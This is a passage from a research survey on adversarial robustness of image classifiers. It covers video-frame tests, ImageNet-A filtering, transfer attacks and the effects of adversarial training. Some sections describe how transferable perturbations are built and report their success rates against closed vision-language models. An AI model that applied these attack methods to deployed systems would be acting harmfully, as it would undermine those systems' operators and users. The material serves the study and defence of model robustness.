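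The reviewers rejected a frame if the movement, background or blur had changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one of the two frames. They saw one pair at a time, because people can miss large changes when they watch a sequence. They then reviewed all the doubtful pairs together and kept a frame only if a strict majority judged the pair similar. For ImageNet-Vid-Robust they accepted 1,109 of 1,314 anchors and 21,070 of 26,029 pairs. For YTBB-Robust they also added missing labels to 834 anchors, or 41% of those they accepted.

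A network gets credit for an anchor only if it classifies every similar frame correctly. If N(a_i) is the set of frames similar to anchor a_i, and y_i is the correct label, the score is

accuracy = 1 − (1/n) Σ_i max_(b ∈ N(a_i)) 1[f(b) ≠ y_i]

The last term is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Replacing N(a_i) with all images within ε of the anchor turns this into robust accuracy.

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 67.5% of the anchor frames correctly. Its accuracy was only 52.5% under the worst-frame rule, which counts an anchor as correct only if the network also classifies every similar nearby frame correctly. For ResNet-152, a larger network with further training on video frames, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. Without human review to remove visibly different frames, this drop would have been 16.2 points instead of 14.6, so those frames explain little of it. Because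 the rule takes the worst of about 20 frames, it overstates the risk for any one frame. An earlier study with a milder measure found a loss of about 3%.

The reviewers also judged whether the frames were similar, which is a looser standard than whether the differences were invisible. Many people could probably tell two of these frames apart side by side but would see no reason to label them differently.

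### Whether attackers need an invisible change

Gilmer and colleagues found no real system where an attacker had to make a change indistinguishable from the original image. They accept that a subtle attack can be easier to deny and can go undetected for longer, but they point out that an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually make a more visible one or start from another image.

Redgrave and Czajka think that small perturbation budgets matter most where a human operator works alongside the model. An operator may recognise a heavily perturbed image as the cause of a failure, but a failure on an image that looks normal remains unexplained. This gives an attacker good reason to prefer subtle changes. However, the operator rarely has the original for comparison, so the image only needs to look unsuspicious, and the candle photograph would pass as well as the altered panda. An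 operator who compares either picture with the model's answer could catch the error, since it is obvious what both pictures show.

An attack on people's judgement would have more need for concealment, because viewers who noticed the alteration might discount it. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person look more trustworthy. Their experiments did not test such traits, though, and participants' forced choices shifted by a few percentage points.

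Artists who cloak their work come closest to needing an invisible change to a particular image. Since 2023 they have been able to use Glaze, a tool from the University of Chicago, to make small computed changes to a picture before publishing it, so that an image generator trained on the picture learns the wrong style. The artist wants to publish that specific picture and wants viewers to see it unspoiled. But the changes don't have to be completely invisible, because an artist may accept a faint texture in return for stronger protection.

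Cloaking is formally an attack, because someone supplies an input meant to make a model fail, although that person is protecting their own work. The panda image causes an error when a finished classifier receives it, while a cloaked picture has to affect a model during training, which security researchers call poisoning. Because the artist has to release the cloaked picture first, whoever trains the generator can collect such pictures and look for a way to remove the changes, so a cloak that works today may fail against a later model. Cloaking therefore shows that invisible changes can be useful in practice, but it gives little reason to defend a deployed classifier against them.

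## How well the failures transfer to other models

Transfer is the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. An attacker who cannot see inside the model under attack (the victim) can compute a perturbation on a public model (the surrogate), or collect photographs that the surrogate gets wrong, and hope that these inputs also fool the victim. For ImageNet-A, the surrogates were the two ResNet-50 models used to filter the photographs, and every other model tested on the photographs is a victim.

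### Measuring transfer

For perturbations, researchers compute altered images x_i′ on the surrogate, send them to the victim f, and count the errors:

success rate = (1/n) Σ_i 1[f(x_i′) ≠ y_i]

For a targeted attack, they count only the cases in which the victim gives the label that the attacker chose.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, point out that a model's own errors inflate an attack's success rate. The ImageNet networks in their comparison misclassified about 25% of unaltered images, so a perturbation that did nothing would still score about 25%. They propose squaring the success rate and subtracting the square of the error rate on unaltered images. The LGV attack had a success rate of 89.6% on ResNet-152 and 45.4% on Inception-v3, a ratio of about two to one. The adjusted scores are 0.751 and 0.149, a ratio of about five to one.

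A natural adversarial example has no unaltered original, so researchers compare a second model's accuracy on the filtered photographs with its accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes. The transfer rate is 100% minus the accuracy on the filtered photographs. Random guessing among ImageNet-A's 200 classes would be right 0.5% of the time.

### Why perturbations transfer

Networks trained for the same task learn some of the same features, so their decision boundaries, where the predicted label changes, partly line up. A linear score shows how much an attacker gains from partial agreement. Let the surrogate's weights be w = s + u and the victim's w′ = s + u′, where s is common to both models and u and u′ are private to each. Suppose that s, u and u′ are equally long and at right angles to one another. An L2 perturbation of size ε, computed on the surrogate, then lowers the victim's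 score by

ε‖w′‖ · cos(w, w′) = ε‖w′‖ / 2

A perturbation of size ε computed on the attacked model would lower its score by ε‖w′‖. The one transferred from the other model has half this effect, so it must be twice as large to cross the same boundary. Random noise of size ε would lower the score far less than either.

This helps explain why transfer experiments allow large perturbations. The usual budget is 16/255, four times the standard budget for white-box tests on ImageNet, and some people notice changes of that size.

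Real networks are not linear, but similar reasoning applies to their gradients. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin et al., 2026) cites earlier studies that relate transfer to how similar the two models' gradients are and how smooth the models are.

### Raising the rate

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* compares many attacks under the same conditions. Each attack computes perturbations of up to 16/255 on ResNet-50 for 1,000 images. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, like ResNet-50, while Swin and ViT are transformers. The figures are error rates.

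| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| The same, with random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 45.3% | 27.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

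Taking ten steps instead of one doubles the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowers it on every other network. The extra steps fit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that the other networks do not share, much as a model can overfit its training data.

The other attacks in the table counter this overfitting. Momentum adds part of the earlier gradients to each new one, which keeps the search from following every local irregularity. Random resizing and padding change the image before each gradient is calculated, so the perturbation cannot depend on exactly how the pixels line up with ResNet-50's filters. OPS combines image transformations with random perturbations. MEF, the best attack that changes only the gradient calculation, reaches 68.4% on ViT by searching for perturbations whose close neighbours also work.

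Some newer attacks did worse than older ones in this benchmark, so a gain reported in a single paper may come partly from weak comparisons. The raw rates also have the fault that Fenaux and Kerschbaum describe. The YAILA attack fooled ViT on 8.3% of images and an adversarially trained network on 39.3%. Almost every weak attack gives about 40% on the adversarially trained network, so the perturbation probably did not cause most of that network's errors.

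Attackers can also use several surrogates at once. In the linear example, averaging the weights of M surrogates keeps the shared part s, while the private parts partly cancel. As a share of the direct effect, the perturbation's effect on the victim becomes

1 / √(2(1 + 1/M))

Attacks built on one surrogate model achieve 50% of the direct effect on the victim, and attacks built on five achieve 65%. This share can never exceed 71%, because the rest of the direct effect depends on the victim's private weights.

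### Other architectures and chosen labels

Perturbations computed on transformers seem to transfer to convolutional networks better than simple attacks do in the other direction. In *TESSER* (2025), such perturbations succeeded on average 86.9% of the time against other transformers and 74.4% of the time against convolutional networks. But that attack was designed for transfer, so the fair comparison is with OPS, not with the plain ten-step attack's 7.5%.

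Transformers were also more vulnerable than convolutional networks in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of medical imaging models. Average black-box attack success ranged across datasets from 84.5% to 100% for transformers and from 52.8% to 95.4% for convolutional networks. The 52.8% comes from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays that can each have several labels. The paper suggests that multiple labels hindered transfer between convolutional networks, though average success against transformers on CheXpert was 100%.

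Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer attacks may be easier than researchers had thought. The best one they compared had an average success rate of 93.5% on undefended ImageNet networks, only a few points below white-box attacks. None of the transfer attacks in their ImageNet comparison had been tested on a defended model.

Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer than untargeted ones. An untargeted perturbation succeeds if the victim model outputs any of ImageNet's 999 wrong labels, and different models may output different ones. A targeted perturbation must produce the same wrong label in every model, so the models must recognise that class by similar features, as well as share weaknesses in recognising the correct one. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), a standard targeted attack succeeded on 0.6% to 2.8% of images, on average, against three transformer classifiers. The paper's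 own method raised this to between 1.0% and 7.7%.

### Closed vision-language models

Success rates are far higher against closed vision-language models, which companies offer as a service without releasing the weights. Jia and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs so that a model would describe a different picture, the target. They used five public models as surrogates, including three versions of CLIP, and had no access to the victims' gradients. The attack takes 300 steps to reduce

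Σ_m ω_m · D(f_m(x + δ), f_m(x_target)), with ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ 16/255

Here f_m gives the features that surrogate m extracts from a picture, and D measures the distance between two sets of features. The attack compares summaries of the whole pictures and also matches groups of small patches. The weight ω_m increases for surrogates on which the altered photograph is approaching the target fastest.

The researchers then asked each victim model to describe the altered photograph and the target picture in at most 25 words. They counted an attack as a success if GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions at 0.5 or more. The table compares their attack, IAU-FOA, with two earlier ones.

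| Victim | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

A similarity of 0.5 is a looser standard than one exact label out of 1,000, which probably explains part of the gap between these rates and the few per cent in *Everywhere Attack*. The average similarity for GPT-5.5 was only 0.56. But few of the successes can be chance matches, because the weakest attack in the same test succeeded on about 0.1% of pairs. Another likely reason for the gap is that many vision-language models process images with CLIP or a similar encoder, so the surrogates may resemble part of the model under attack. The companies do not disclose which encoders they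 use.

Jia and colleagues also measured how much input variation and the weighting of surrogates contributed to the attack's success, using 100 pairs on each of six closed models. The full attack succeeded on 85.5% of these pairs, compared with 75.0% of all 1,000, so the smaller set was easier. The rate fell to 67.5% without random changes to brightness and colour balance during the attack, and to 80.0% with equal weights for all five surrogates.

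Letting a model reason before it answers seems to protect it little against these attacks. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that FOA, the forerunner of IAU-FOA, succeeded on 27.7% of pairs against the reasoning version of GPT-5.4. Jia and colleagues measured 29.6% for FOA on GPT-5.4, although the two set-ups may differ.

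An attacker can reuse the same perturbation on different photographs. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single perturbation per target. On photographs not used to compute it, the perturbation succeeded 61.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 56.7% against Gemini 2.0.

Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. IAU-FOA did worse on GPT-5.6 Sol than on GPT-5.5, but slightly better on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash. A different attack, in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% of the time on Claude 4.7. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), small versions of GPT-5 resisted attack better than small versions of GPT-4.1, but that attack altered the text as well as the image.

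### The first results on ImageNet-A

The photographs in ImageNet-A at first fooled other networks almost as thoroughly as they fooled ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues reported these accuracies in the early versions of their paper, when the networks were current:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 1.31% |
| ResNet-34 | 1.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | about 2% |
| ResNeXt-50, trained on stylised images | 2.09% |
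| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 7.3% |

A network trained on stylised images scored 2.09% on the natural adversarial photographs. The stylised images are ImageNet pictures with textures taken from works of art, which should make a network rely less on texture. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this result as evidence that the photographs also fool models trained on different data. However, the network was a weak classifier even on normal photographs of the same 200 classes. It scored only 65.87% on them, compared with 89.22% for the ordinary ResNeXt-50 and usually above 90% for ordinary classifiers.

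The photographs produce error rates of 93% to 99%, far above the 7.5% to 36.5% for the plain ten-step perturbations. The comparison favours the photographs because many of them are hard for any classifier, whereas a perturbation attack usually starts from an image that most networks get right.

### Errors specific to the filter model

Filtering puts the filter model near zero by construction, whatever its quality. Suppose that models A and B each misclassify 11% of a pool of photographs, and that B also gets half of A's errors wrong. B's error rate on the photographs that A fails is

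P(B wrong | A wrong) = P(both wrong) / P(A wrong) = 5.5% / 11% = 50%

Suppose models A and B are equally accurate on a pool of images, and B misclassifies half of the images that A misclassifies. On a test set containing only A's errors, A would score 0% and B would score 50%. Filtering with B instead would reverse the scores. A third model, equally accurate on the pool but sharing 80% of A's errors, would score 20% on the set filtered with A, lower than B only because its errors overlap more with A's.

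Other networks of the time shared most of ResNet-50's failures, judging by DenseNet-121, which failed on about 98% of the photographs. The strict filter increased this overlap by removing most of the near misses that a slightly different network would have classified correctly.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) shows the selection effect by plotting many models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The trend bends sharply at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the accuracy of random guessing. For more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

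At accuracies above 90%, a one-point gain on ImageNet removes over a tenth of the remaining errors, so it is a larger improvement than it seems. Still, the bend falls at the accuracy of the filter model, which is hard to explain unless the filtering caused it. On test sets not filtered against a model, Taori and colleagues found smaller initial drops in accuracy but slower progress afterwards.

Hendrycks and colleagues found the same steep rise when they added a form of self-attention to a ResNeXt-101. Its accuracy on normal photographs improved by less than one percentage point, while its accuracy on ImageNet-A improved by about ten.

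By 2025, models had nearly solved ImageNet-A. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025), which Meta trained on 5.4 billion captioned images and then on video, classifies 92.6% of ImageNet-A correctly without further training for the task. It scores 88.2% on ObjectNet, a set of staged photographs that were not filtered with a model. ImageNet-A no longer looks harder than ObjectNet, although the two sets cover different classes.

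Models can make this progress without training on captions. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learned from images alone and reaches 86.9% with the addition of a simple classifier trained on ImageNet. Guo found enough wrong labels that further gains will mean little. The test photographs also came from public websites, so some may have been among the billions of images that recent models trained on.

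### Criticism of filtered test sets, and a reply

Language researchers had seen the same pattern with SWAG, an adversarially filtered test of common sense in which a model chooses the most likely continuation of a situation. Taori and colleagues report that the best model scored 59% when SWAG appeared, while a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%. They take this as further evidence that adversarial filtration can produce tests that are hard only for a particular class of existing models. A ranking based on such a test puts the filter model and similar models at a disadvantage, as in the example of A and B.

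Hendrycks and colleagues have a reply that concerns attacks rather than rankings. A black-box attacker exploits the errors that models have in common, so a victim's resemblance to the filter model is an advantage for the attacker. That is a good argument as long as the resemblance lasts. Photographs from ImageNet-A would have fooled DenseNet-121 on almost every try. Against the largest Perception Encoder, an attacker would need about 13.5 tries on average (1/0.074), roughly twice as many as with random ImageNet validation images, on which the model is 85.4% accurate. (The validation images cover all 1,000 classes, including many that are easy to confuse.)

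An attacker could use a recent public model to filter a new collection of images. The same criticism would apply to that collection, and its usefulness against a closed model would depend on how many errors the two models shared.

### What survives a change of model, file or camera

Perturbation methods also become less effective as models change. The title of the 2025 paper on M-Attack, the predecessor of M-Attack-V2, gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 (cited in *SGHA-Attack*, 2026). Jia and colleagues measured 28.5% for M-Attack on GPT-5.5, though they may have scored success differently. Their own attack reaches 69.6% on the same model, so better methods have recovered much of the loss.

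JPEG compression only slightly weakens recent perturbations. Jia and colleagues processed their altered photographs in several ways before sending them to the six closed models, again with 100 pairs for each. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, reduced it to 60.5%. The median filter reduced the success rate of the older M-Attack-V2 more, from 63.8% to 34.3%.

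The spread is even wider in the classifier benchmark. Against DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean an image before classification, the plain ten-step attack succeeded on 8.7% of images and OPS on 88.9%. So perturbations that depend less on the details of one surrogate also seem to depend less on exact pixel values.

Compression should matter even less for ImageNet-A. Its photographs come from websites, where images are usually compressed already, and each was included only if both ResNet-50s misclassified it on ten different crops. Recompressing an image is unlikely to remove a failure that persists across crops.

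Photographing a perturbed image from a print or screen is a harder test of the perturbation, because the camera records new pixel values and the angle, focus and light all change. Jia and colleagues imitated changes in exposure and colour when computing the perturbation, but tested only image files. Even the much larger patterns that Wang and colleagues printed for traffic signs rarely fooled a car.

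Natural adversarial examples are photographs that classifiers get wrong because of the scene itself, but a second photograph of the same scene may not cause the same error. Classifiers' answers can change between neighbouring video frames, as they did for the swimming alligator. A system that processes continuous video may therefore recover within a fraction of a second. Someone who uploads a single chosen photograph prevents this recovery, because the model receives only the frame that fails.

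## What adversarial training does for natural hard images

Adversarial training makes networks much harder to fool with small pixel changes. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether it also helps on ImageNet-A. They reported a small gain in the January 2020 version of their paper and a small loss in the version published in 2021.

### Two versions of one experiment

For the 2020 version, the team trained a ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, from scratch on the 200 ImageNet classes that ImageNet-A covers. They then repeated the training with random noise, with FGSM perturbations, and with ten-step PGD perturbations. They drew the perturbation budget for each image at random between 0 and 8/255 so that the network would train on perturbations of many sizes.

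| Added to training images | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A photographs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.22% | 1.31% | 98 |
| Random noise | 88.93% | 2.13% | 160 |
| FGSM | 83.95% | 2.28% | 171 |
| PGD, ten steps | 81.88% | 2.69% | 202 |

After PGD training, the network correctly classified 104 more of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, but 734 fewer of the 10,000 ordinary validation images of the same classes. Training with random noise gave 59% of that gain and lost only 29 correct classifications on the ordinary images, so most of the benefit did not depend on attacking the network. The paper calls the gains "hardly worth the cost".

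For the 2021 version, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50, which scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. They compared it with an already adversarially trained network from Wong, Rice and Kolter's *Fast is better than free* (2020), which scored 1.68%, classifying 37 fewer photographs correctly. The 2021 paper therefore states that adversarial training lowers performance, and it omits the earlier runs.

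The two versions report opposite results because they test different networks. In 2020 the team changed only the perturbations, so the tiny gain probably came from them. In 2021 they compared their own network with one that other researchers had trained, so any other difference in training could have caused the loss. Such differences can have a larger effect than adversarial training had in either version. The 2021 paper lists 4.81% for an ordinary ResNeXt-50, compared with 1.31% for the ordinary one in the 2020 experiment, which was trained on only 200 classes.

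Liu and colleagues tested three more adversarially trained ResNet-50s, which scored 2.0%, 2.3% and 2.6%. Counting Wong, Rice and Kolter's network, two of the four scored below the new ordinary ResNet-50 and two above it. Adversarial training therefore makes no clear difference to a network of this kind. But such a network scores close to random guessing even without adversarial training, so harm could only show up in networks that start with a higher score.

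Other changes to training helped ResNet-50 more. Its accuracy reached 6.6% with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, and 7.3% with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Pre-training on the full ImageNet collection raised it to 11.41%. After further training on 80% of ImageNet-A itself, the network still classified less than 2% of the remaining photographs correctly.

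### Effective and relative robustness

Adversarial training changes a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, and that alone affects its accuracy on hard ones, since better classifiers usually do better on any new set of photographs. Taori and colleagues give an example with two models. One scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on photographs collected in a different way, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Ranking the models by accuracy on the new photographs would make the second look more robust, when it may simply be a better classifier.

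Taori and colleagues therefore measure robustness in two ways. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of model f on the standard test and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with standard accuracy x usually reach. Effective robustness is the accuracy beyond that trend:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Relative robustness compares a model f′, trained with some robustness method, with the same model f trained without it:

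τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

The researchers estimated β from 78 ordinary ImageNet networks. They converted each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line to the converted values. The line fits closely on most test sets.

Suppose an ordinary network scores 76% on the standard test and 64% on the shifted one, exactly on the trend. After adversarial training it scores 62% and 51%. If ordinary networks with 62% standard accuracy usually score 48% on the shifted test, then

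ρ = 51 − 48 = 3 points

τ = 51 − 64 = −13 points

After adversarial training, the network classifies the shifted photographs more accurately than other networks with the same standard accuracy, but less accurately than it did before. The original network is therefore the better choice for those photographs.

When the original network lies on the trend, the two measures are related by

τ(f′) = ρ(f′) − [β(acc₁(f)) − β(acc₁(f′))]

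The bracketed term is the accuracy a model is expected to lose on shifted images, given the fall in its standard accuracy. In the example, this loss is 64 − 48 = 16 points. Adversarial training helps on a set of real photographs only if it adds more effective robustness than this expected loss. Taori and colleagues call a method useful only if both measures are positive, and they found few models that meet this condition.

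### Attack robustness across 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The natural test sets included ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, a newer test set built by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure. The researchers also attacked the models with 100 steps of PGD at four small budgets, up to 2/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm.

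They then asked whether models that withstand these attacks also have effective robustness on real photographs. They measured this with the correlation coefficient r, which is 1 or −1 when two quantities lie on a straight line and 0 when neither helps to predict the other by a straight line. For ImageNetV2, r was −0.05. An appendix gives values for every natural test set, with a slightly different figure for ImageNetV2:

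| Natural test | Correlation with robustness to PGD |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.12 |
| Single video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.30 |
| Single video frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.35 |
| Worst of about 20 neighbouring frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.84 |
| Worst of about 20 neighbouring frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.70 |

Except in the video tests, a model's resistance to small pixel changes barely predicts its performance on real photographs. For ImageNetV2, this is partly because almost every model lay within about two points of the trend, leaving little variation to predict. The correlations also cover every model with a robustness method or extra training data, including many not designed to resist attacks.

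The figures for single networks point the same way. Taori and colleagues list an ordinary ResNet-50 and two adversarially trained ones:

| ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy under the four attacks | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 21.24% | −0.77 points |
| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.42% | about 60% | 0.53 points |
| Adversarially trained at 8/255 | 47.91% | 46.97% | 1.35 points |

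Training at 8/255 added about two points of effective robustness but lowered standard accuracy by 28 points. The ImageNetV2 loss predicted from that drop is far larger than two points, so relative robustness must be strongly negative. Liu and colleagues measured such a loss directly in their own ResNet-50, whose ImageNetV2 accuracy fell from 63.3% to 53.0% with adversarial training at 4/255.

On ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines because the trend bends at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the model used to filter the dataset. With this fit, they found no relation between robustness to attacks and effective robustness. Robustness methods of all kinds also had little effect on ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A.

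### Neighbouring video frames

The high correlations in the video tests make sense, because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, much as a perturbed image differs from its original. In these tests, acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the anchor frames and acc₂ is its accuracy under the worst-frame rule. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points on YTBB-Robust, meaning they lost less accuracy between an anchor frame and its neighbours than ordinary models with the same anchor accuracy.

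Relative robustness was nevertheless negative, averaging −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. These averages cover only ResNet-50 variants, because a fair comparison needs the same starting network. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s had effective robustness of 4.3 and 3.9 points on the two datasets, lower than that of the whole group.

An approximate calculation shows how both results can hold. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Shankar and colleagues tested scored 52.5% under the worst-frame rule on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. From that baseline, an average adversarially trained version would score 52.5 − 8.5 = 44.0%. An ordinary network with the same anchor accuracy as the adversarially trained version would score 44.0 − 4.3 = 39.7%. The network would therefore be expected to lose 12.8 points from its fall in standard accuracy, and adversarial training recovers only 4.3 of them.

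The ordinary ResNet-50 is therefore the better choice for a user who needs correct labels on video. On YTBB-Robust, adversarial training lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point on average, and some networks improve. But that test set's classes match ImageNet's poorly, so its results are noisier.

Other methods did better on video. On the single frames of YTBB-Robust, a ResNet-50 trained on heavily JPEG-compressed images had an effective robustness of 5.4 points and a relative robustness of 6.3, but the advantage did not carry over consistently to other natural test sets. Among models trained on extra data, only EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained with 300 million extra images, combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness across neighbouring frames (2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust).

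### Artistic renditions

Adversarial training has a better record on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 pictures that show 200 ImageNet classes as paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions. The pictures are real and unmodified, but nobody chose them because a model misclassified them. Taori and colleagues report one adversarially trained network with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R therefore rose by 5.7 points, although its lower standard accuracy predicted a loss of roughly 17.

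That network also has extra layers that smooth its internal features, so the gain might not come from adversarial training alone. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training can help on its own. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50, which has no such layers, scored 40.3% on ImageNet-R, compared with 35.4% for the ordinary version, even though its accuracy on standard photographs was almost ten points lower. Taori and colleagues also found gains on both measures for a set of black-and-white sketches.

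Resisting attacks does not generally bring this benefit. Across the models that Taori and colleagues tested, robustness to attacks had a correlation of only 0.30 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment, which distorts training images by perturbing the weights of an image-processing network, reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points when combined with another augmentation method. Some models trained with large extra datasets did better, reaching up to 29.1 points, but those datasets may have contained many renditions.

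### AdvProp

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which, unlike most adversarial training, aims to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs. The network trains on both unaltered and perturbed images but keeps separate normalisation statistics for each, so that the perturbed images do not distort how it processes unaltered ones. After training, it uses the statistics for unaltered images.

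Taori and colleagues tested EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks, with and without AdvProp. Both versions used the same automatic data augmentation. Each cell gives the figure without AdvProp, then with it.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy under the four attacks | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 78.72% → 78.54% | 30.69% → 46.54% | −0.07 → −0.23 |
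| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.55% → 82.69% | 34.24% → 50.72% | 0.17 → 0.42 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 84.13% → 84.76% | 34.29% → 50.67% | 0.14 → 0.75 |

AdvProp raised accuracy under these mild attacks by about 16 points with almost no loss in standard accuracy, and the largest network in the table gained standard accuracy. Since standard accuracy does not fall, there is no predicted loss to offset. The changes on ImageNetV2 are still too small to mean much, because that test has only 10,000 images. On ImageNet-R, an AdvProp network reached 57.8% accuracy, the highest of any model without extra training data, and had an effective robustness of 7.5 points.

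Xie and colleagues report that AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A and 0.7 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet-A gain is much larger than any in the 2020 ResNeXt experiment, but most of it may reflect a classifier that is better overall. ImageNet-A accuracy usually rises by at least 8 points for each extra point on ordinary photographs, so the 0.7-point gain would predict at least 5.6 of the 7.0 points, if that gain was the same size on the 200 classes in ImageNet-A.

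### Matched pairs in ARES-Bench

AdvProp is unusual among adversarial training methods in that it does not reduce standard accuracy. The best evidence of how ordinary adversarial training affects networks whose ImageNet-A accuracy is high enough to fall comes from ARES-Bench, Liu and colleagues' 2023 benchmark of 55 ImageNet models. They adversarially trained networks of several designs themselves, using three PGD steps and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and tested them on real photographs as well as under attack. Each cell in the table gives the normal network's accuracy, then that of the adversarially trained one.

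| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% → 66.1% | 0.1% → 2.6% | 17.9% → 9.1% | 35.4% → 40.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% → 72.4% | 6.4% → 5.4% | 20.0% → 13.0% | 40.5% → 47.2% |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 81.5% → 70.1% | 16.3% → 3.4% | 22.9% → 11.0% | 44.2% → 42.0% |
| ViT-B | 75.8% → 73.4% | 11.4% → 8.9% | 13.2% → 12.7% | 32.8% → 50.7% |
| Swin-B | 83.4% → 76.8% | 35.8% → 13.1% | 25.5% → 15.5% | 46.6% → 53.5% |
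| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% → 78.1% | 41.3% → 14.1% | 27.1% → 17.7% | 53.5% → 59.4% |

The benchmark has eleven such pairs in which neither network had extra training data. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A in ten of them and on ObjectNet in all eleven, but raised it on ImageNet-R in ten. The normal networks mostly came from public releases, so other differences in training may account for part of each gap.

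ResNet-50 is the one network whose ImageNet-A accuracy rose with adversarial training, but it started near zero only because it was the model used to filter the images. Almost any retraining changes its errors somewhat, so that it classifies a few more of the photographs correctly. A new ordinary ResNet-50 in the 2021 paper scored 2.17% without training on perturbed images, so a rise to 2.6% is not evidence of robustness.

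Adversarial training severely reduces the strongest networks' accuracy on natural hard images. ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, classified 3,098 ImageNet-A photographs correctly with normal training and 1,058 with adversarial training. An attacker who submits these photographs in random order would need, on average, about 1.7 tries to fool the normal version and 1.2 to fool the adversarially trained one.

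The fall in standard accuracy is large enough to explain the fall on ImageNet-A. Adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-L's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 6.2 points. The trend is a loss of 8 or more ImageNet-A points for each point of standard accuracy, which predicts a larger drop than the actual 27.2 points. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L also scores higher on ImageNet-A than a normally trained ResNet-152 with the same standard accuracy, at 14.1% compared with 6.4%.

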